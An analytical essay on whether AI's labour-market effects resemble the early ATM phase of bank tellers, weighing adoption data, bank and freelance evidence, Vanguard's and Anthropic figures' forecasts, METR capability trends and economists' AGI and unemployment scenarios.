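The 39.5% suggests that employers well beyond the AI companies are changing what jobs contain. But it is a share of the decline, so it doesn't measure how much the typical job has changed. An employer might stop mentioning routine drafting because everyone now has a chatbot but change nothing else, which is what the ATM phase would look like. Average exposure also partly recovered after 2023, and higher interest rates could have changed the mix of jobs even without AI. The data end in mid-2025, before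 much of the recent growth in coding agents.

### How banks use AI

By May 2026, 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 19.8% of businesses nationally, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The big banks have adopted it much more widely. Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, reports that JPMorgan Chase's internal AI platform had 200,000 users within eight months of its release in 2024, and that over 90% of Bank of America's employees use its internal assistant. The banks' figures are self-reported and measure how many people use the tools, not how much the work has changed.

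Morgan Stanley's Debrief tool is a better example of a changed process. It turns a client meeting into notes, a to-do list, a draft email and an entry in the customer database. An adviser or assistant used to produce these one after another, and now someone only has to check and edit the output. The meeting, which is what the client pays for, stays the same.

Banks have been slower to let AI act alone. Sisodia cites a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey predates most of today's agents, so the 2% has probably risen. But a bank must answer to customers and regulators for a wrongly refused loan, so it has reason to keep people involved even when the software is good.

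There are also hints of a later stage. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reported in July that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI. In September, *Tech leaders say AI could end humanity. Banks still love it* (Place, 2026) found banks as enthusiastic as ever about using AI to cut costs. A hiring freeze doesn't prove that a bank has redesigned its work, though teller jobs shrank in much the same way.

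### Customers who stop coming

Mobile banking hurt tellers most by removing customers' reason to visit a branch. AI could do the same to professions whose customers mainly want information, such as financial advice. So far, *AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard* (Almazora, 2026) reports that investors increasingly ask chatbots for advice, but that doing so seems to make them value human advisers more.

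Vanguard sells financial advice, so it has a stake in that result. Surveys of what people value are also a weak guide to what they will pay for in five years. Someone may trust an adviser more than a chatbot and still stop paying for the adviser once the chatbot is good enough for ordinary questions.

Freelance work gives stronger evidence of customers leaving. Kharazian and colleagues describe an earlier study by Stevens of firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. These firms later adopted AI more intensively and spent less on freelancers. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent only about three cents more on AI. This is close to what happened to bank branches, because the client gets the job done another way without the freelancer hearing about it. Freelancers also aren't counted in the client's headcount, so a firm could add employees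 while reducing the total amount of human work it paid for.

### Layoffs that executives blame on AI

Some chief executives describe a much more abrupt change. In *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?*, Pizzolato (2026) reports that the heads of the payments companies Block and Bolt have named AI as a major cause of layoffs. But Tania Babina, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, says there is no systematic evidence that AI is taking jobs.

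Both could be right, since a few firms can replace staff with AI without producing a pattern across the economy. But an executive's explanation for job cuts is poor evidence even about a single firm, because investors would rather hear that AI has made the company efficient than that it hired too many people in 2021 or that sales are weak. A better test is whether the company still does the same amount of work a year later, with AI doing the former employees' share. If it has dropped products or hired contractors, AI was probably not the main reason for the cuts.

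Kristin Milchanowski, the chief AI and data officer of the Canadian bank BMO, called AI-related layoffs "lazy", according to Crosman (2026), in *'It's lazy:' BMO's Milchanowski on AI-related layoffs*. That is a criticism of managers, though, and people still lose their jobs in such layoffs.

Babina's statement holds up well if "taking jobs" means layoffs. It is too strong if it includes jobs that employers never filled, because the payroll studies of young workers are systematic evidence, even if they can't yet separate AI from other causes. Firms can also reorganise without shrinking. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found that firms investing in earlier kinds of AI developed flatter hierarchies, with a larger share of junior workers and smaller shares of middle managers and senior staff. That pattern may not hold for language models,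 since junior hiring has recently been weak.

### A disagreement inside Vanguard

Two Vanguard economists describe AI's current effect on work differently. In a Project Syndicate commentary that Vanguard (2026) republished on June 30, Joe Davis, the firm's global chief economist, put AI in an "automation phase, where it simply replaces human tasks". He wrote that AI must then pass through an augmentation phase, in which it makes workers better at their jobs, before it leads to new products and industries. In a column that Vanguard first published on July 22, Schickling wrote that today's language models automate certain tasks "but augment many more".

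Some of this may be loose wording, because Davis and Schickling both expect AI to lead eventually to "products, services, and industries that we have not yet envisioned", a phrase that appears in both columns. But the order of the phases affects how worried workers should be. Davis describes AI as replacing people's tasks now and becoming more helpful later, while Schickling describes it as mostly helpful now, with serious disruption coming later, if at all.

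The Census answers support Schickling's view of the present, since far more firms say AI enhanced employees' work than say it took over their tasks. Davis's description fits some occupations better. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from 2024 and separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. For example, when someone asks how to repair a machine, the user's activity is repairing and the AI's is explaining. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

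They concluded that AI may mostly assist people in physical occupations such as food preparation and repair, but may perform more of the tasks itself in media and financial operations. Their data came from chatbot conversations that took place before coding agents became common. An agent that completes a two-hour task while its user does something else is closer to automation than anything in those data.

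### Can one phase describe the whole economy?

"Closer to the ATM phase" was a fair description of the average American business in 2026. Three-quarters of businesses did not use AI, and most of those that did had changed nothing else. But firms varied widely. Programmers at one AI company already directed agents that wrote most of the code, while advisers at one bank used AI to write up their meetings. The telephone companies' switch to dial service was just as uneven, reaching some cities many years before their neighbours.

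Schickling expects serious disruption when firms redesign work around a technology. Software companies are now doing that, but the number of developers has held up, perhaps because customers want so much more software. A bank or an insurer that reorganised in the same way might not find many more customers for its accounts or policies, so its clerks could lose their jobs at a stage when programmers had kept theirs. Assigning the whole economy to a single phase would hide that difference between industries.

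## Do few losses so far show that fears are overblown?

Even if Schickling is right that AI is still in its ATM phase, the comparison supports only the claim that AI isn't eliminating many jobs yet. Teller jobs fell in the phase that followed, so Schickling needs another reason to call fears of widespread job loss overblown.

### How much the record so far can prove

Low job losses in 2026 are strong evidence only against forecasts of heavy losses by now. Someone who expects heavy losses in the 2030s and someone who expects none at all would both have expected few losses in 2026.

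A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will eventually cause widespread job loss, but expects this to happen slowly. The reader puts the chance of seeing few losses by now at 80% if widespread job loss is coming and 95% if it isn't. Seeing few losses should then lower the reader's estimate only from 30% to about 27%. A second reader also starts at 30% but expects the losses to come fast, and so replaces the 80% with 20%. That reader's estimate should fall to about 8%.

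Schickling is responding to people who have argued since 2022 that AI will "quickly eliminate" large numbers of white-collar jobs, and the employment figures are strong evidence against that prediction. But his conclusion covers fears of widespread job loss in general, and the same figures are little evidence against slower losses.

### Will new work replace the old?

Schickling also points to the new work he expects if AI becomes a general-purpose technology. It seems fairly likely to become one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, AI experts gave an average probability of 70% that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity.

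Vanguard's Joe Davis has been less consistent about this. In February, Vanguard's *How AI will reshape work, not replace it* (2026) summarised his view that AI is emerging as "a true general-purpose technology". By June he was writing, in the commentary that Vanguard republished, that it might take another year or two to know whether AI would be as transformative as the personal computer, and that AI would become a general-purpose technology only if it got past its current phase.

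That condition weakens the reassurance, because the new industries would arrive when AI moves beyond what it does now, which is also when Schickling expects the serious disruption. Workers would need to know whether the new jobs or the losses will come first, and whether they could do the new jobs, since few former tellers became payment-platform engineers.

Davis also argues that workers who become ten times as productive will earn and spend more, which will create jobs for others. This holds if employers share the gains. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the labour share, roughly the part of national output that goes to wages, fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. It had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. Most of the fall probably has little to do with AI, but it shows that output can grow without wages keeping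 up.

Economic theory supports Schickling more over the long run than the short run. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that in standard models, rapid technological change has no lasting effect on employment but could raise or lower it in the short run. If employment falls, it may not recover soon enough to help a worker who loses a job at 45.

In Vanguard's own *Megatrends and AI* (2024), Davis said that automation by AI could lead to job loss in "upwards of 20% of occupations", and called the technology "disruptive, not dystopian". If those occupations hold a fifth of America's roughly 160 million jobs, and employment in each falls by 39%, as it did for tellers between 2010 and 2025, about 12.5 million jobs would disappear. Over fifteen years, that is about 70,000 a month, small beside the million or more layoffs in an ordinary month.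 Over three years, it would be nearly 350,000 a month. Whether fears are overblown therefore depends a great deal on how quickly the losses come.

For the other four-fifths of occupations, Davis expected AI to save about 43% of workers' time. If their current work takes 57% of the time it used to, they would need about 75% more work to fill the same hours. Davis expects higher-value tasks to fill the gap. That may happen, but workers would have to find a lot of new work.

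### Vanguard's growth forecast

Vanguard expects AI to speed up overall economic growth. Davis forecasts that the American economy will grow by perhaps 3% in 2027, while the Federal Reserve expects 2%, according to Vanguard (2026).

Faster growth doesn't necessarily mean more jobs. An economy's growth is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in output per hour. To grow by 3%, an economy needs about 1% more hours of work if output per hour rises by 2%, but about 1% fewer if it rises by 4%. In February, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr set out three scenarios, one of which was a "jobless boom" (Gioino, 2026).

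The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the teller comparison. Davis wrote in June that AI would have to move past its current automation phase for the forecast to come true. If that happened by the end of 2027, the phase would have lasted about five years from the release of ChatGPT, compared with three decades for cash machines. However, Davis's phases differ from Schickling's, and in July Davis attributed the extra growth mainly to rising AI investment and adoption. Building data centres can raise growth before office work changes much. Still, Vanguard is giving investors and workers rather different impressions of how soon AI will transform the economy.

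### Range of tasks and speed of improvement

Cash machines took over a few tasks in one small occupation. Tellers who left could look for work in an economy that the machines had hardly touched. If AI shrinks many office occupations at once, a displaced clerk will find fewer similar jobs to move into.

The range of work AI can do is still limited. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines data on how people use Anthropic's Claude with estimates of which tasks language models could do. By that measure, about 30% of workers have practically no tasks that AI covers, according to Digital Applied (2026). They include cooks, mechanics and bartenders, whose work is physical and in person. Those jobs may be safe, but they are not an obvious next step for an accounts clerk who loses their job.

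Anthropic's Peter McCrory also points out that every occupation in the government's database includes tasks that Claude does not handle. This is good evidence that AI can't yet replace whole occupations task by task. But teller jobs fell once customers stopped coming to branches, even though neither cash machines nor phones ever did everything a teller did.

AI is also improving much faster than cash machines did. A cash machine in 2005 did much the same things for customers as one in 1985. The research organisation METR tracks the longest software tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. The median expert in the survey had forecast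 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

The median expert also expected models to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an unusually accurate forecasting record) expected it by 2028. Assuming the figure doubles every six months from May, it would pass eight hours in January 2027.

Schickling can reply that better AI doesn't automatically mean fewer jobs. *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (Peregian Digital Hub, 2026) reports an estimate by McCrory that supports this reply. He estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, which is more than a 400-fold increase over the two years. Yet unemployment was only 4.2% in June 2026. Something other than the amount of AI available must have been limiting its effect on jobs.

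### Thirty years or five?

In banking, the second phase depended on the smartphone, which was invented separately from the cash machine. The three decades between them therefore depended largely on when engineers happened to develop phones and mobile networks. With AI, better versions of the same technology could bring about both phases, so there is no particular reason to expect another gap of thirty years.

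The length of the gap matters a great deal to an individual worker. The table is for a worker who is 30 when a technology arrives and plans to retire at 67. Employment in the worker's occupation holds steady during the gap, then falls by 39% over fifteen years, as teller employment did.

| | Gap of 30 years | Gap of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Age when the occupation starts to shrink | 60 | 35 |
| Working years left | 7 | 32 |
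| Size of the occupation when the worker is 50 | Unchanged | 39% smaller |

With the longer gap, the worker has almost a full career before the job losses start. Schickling says that the ATM threatened mid-career tellers in the 1980s much less than many people had forecast. He is right, but those tellers were safe largely because the next phase was so far away. Someone who was 30 when ChatGPT came out will be 35 in late 2027.

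A 35-year-old does have more time than a 60-year-old to benefit from retraining. An occupation that starts shrinking sooner also won't necessarily shrink faster. A fall of 39% over fifteen years is a little over 3% a year, well below the one in ten tellers who leave each year anyway. If the same fall took three years, the occupation would shrink by about 15% a year. Employers with 10% turnover would then have to lay people off even if they hired nobody.

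### What could slow AI down

There are good reasons to expect a gap longer than five years. Regulators can require a person to approve a loan or sign a medical report. A new tool must also fit customers' habits and firms' routines, contracts and old software. AT&T took almost sixty years to switch fully to dial telephones.

Economists who took part in Karger and colleagues' study gave similar reasons for expecting modest effects. Some noted that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others thought shortages of chips and energy would hold AI back, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

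These obstacles may be weaker for AI than for earlier technologies. A bank had to buy a cash machine, install it and keep it full of money, whereas an office with computers can start using a new model the day it comes out. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start, then take customers from firms that change slowly. But new companies can't avoid regulation, and a hospital or insurer can't reorganise quickly. So far, the signs of reorganisation are strong in software and weak almost everywhere else, as we would expect if these obstacles matter.

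### Amodei, McCrory and Barr

The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On May 28, 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported his view that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

Retellings often make the warning more extreme. SIEPR says he predicted the loss of half of white-collar jobs and 20% unemployment, which leaves out "entry-level" and the lower end of his unemployment range. The period he gave runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Nothing close to his numbers had happened by May 2026, so the fastest version of his forecast was wrong, but the rest of the period is still to come.

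Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* how Amodei's emphasis has changed since then. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that people could become far more productive by concentrating on the tenth of a job that AI can't do. In June he said that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. These views are compatible if the tenth left to humans keeps people employed for a while and then shrinks too. But a forecast that allows for both outcomes is hard to test without dates.

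In July 2026, McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market. He found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He also found that people with more expertise in a subject succeed more often with Claude and recover better from its mistakes. After six months of use, people are more successful and more likely to treat it as a "thought partner". He argues that if Claude could do the work alone, the user's experience shouldn't matter.

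That is a sensible test of whether AI still needs skilled people, but those who keep using Claude for six months may be the ones it suited from the start. The result could also change with a better model. McCrory accepts that the effects could be much larger if AI begins to automate innovation.

His forecast also covers a much shorter period than Amodei's. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027, almost three years before Amodei's period ends, so both men could turn out to be right. They also work for the same company, which profits when employers believe that AI is powerful but has reason to worry if the public believes it is dangerous, so neither man's view obviously serves the company better than the other's.

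Barr accepts much of Schickling's evidence but not his conclusion. In September he said AI had not yet had a material impact on the labour market but that governments and businesses should prepare anyway (Campbell, 2026, *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*). In November he again saw "relatively little displacement", but warned of possible "serious short-term disruptions" without predicting them, Reuters reported. In March he had said that AI would probably strengthen the economy in the long run, possibly after significant disruption to the labour market.

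Schickling could be right that widespread job loss is unlikely, and Barr, who is thinking about risk, could still be right to prepare for it. Suppose preparing for mass displacement costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if displacement came. Preparing is then worth the money at any probability above 10%. Whether a fear is "overblown" depends on how likely the fearful person thinks the event is, and Schickling gives no probability of his own.

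Barr also worries about the effects of a short disruption. In February he said that for young workers in exposed fields "the short run may have long-term consequences", as Fortune (2026) reported. People who start work in a weak labour market tend to earn less for years afterwards, so those who graduated in 2025 may still be behind even if hiring recovers in 2028.

### Why a date for capable AI is not a date for job loss

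The June 2026 survey asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

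The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. Including it gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. These figures are only approximate because they combine median answers to two questions.

Job losses could come well before AGI. The definition requires AI to beat professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that outperformed every clerk but not the best trial lawyers would not count as AGI. Clerks could lose their jobs decades before the panel agreed that AGI existed.

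Losses could also come later. The definition lets the system cost up to five times as much as human labour, and no employer would pay $150 an hour for software to replace somebody who costs $30 unless the software were far better or faster. Regulations and routines would slow the adoption of even cheap AI, and lower prices might bring in enough new customers to keep people employed.

Karger and colleagues separated AI's capability from its economic effects. They asked 69 economists to imagine a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people, including all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, at most cognitive and physical tasks. In this scenario AI is as cheap and reliable as people, but firms may be slow to adopt it. The economists gave it a 14% chance of best describing 2030. The survey ended in February 2026. In the institute's later survey, both experts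 and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected in mid-2025.

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected unemployment of only 6% in both 2030 and 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). That is far below Amodei's 10–20%, but unemployment counts only people who are looking for work. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed roughly half of the fall by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

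Together, these forecasts imply that the share of adults in work would fall from about 60% to about 52%, while the unemployment rate would rise by only two percentage points. The economists were also very unsure, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect highly capable AI to have different effects, and less because they expect it to arrive at different times. For example, two people could agree that AI will outperform every office worker by 2035 but disagree about how many office workers will remain in 2040.
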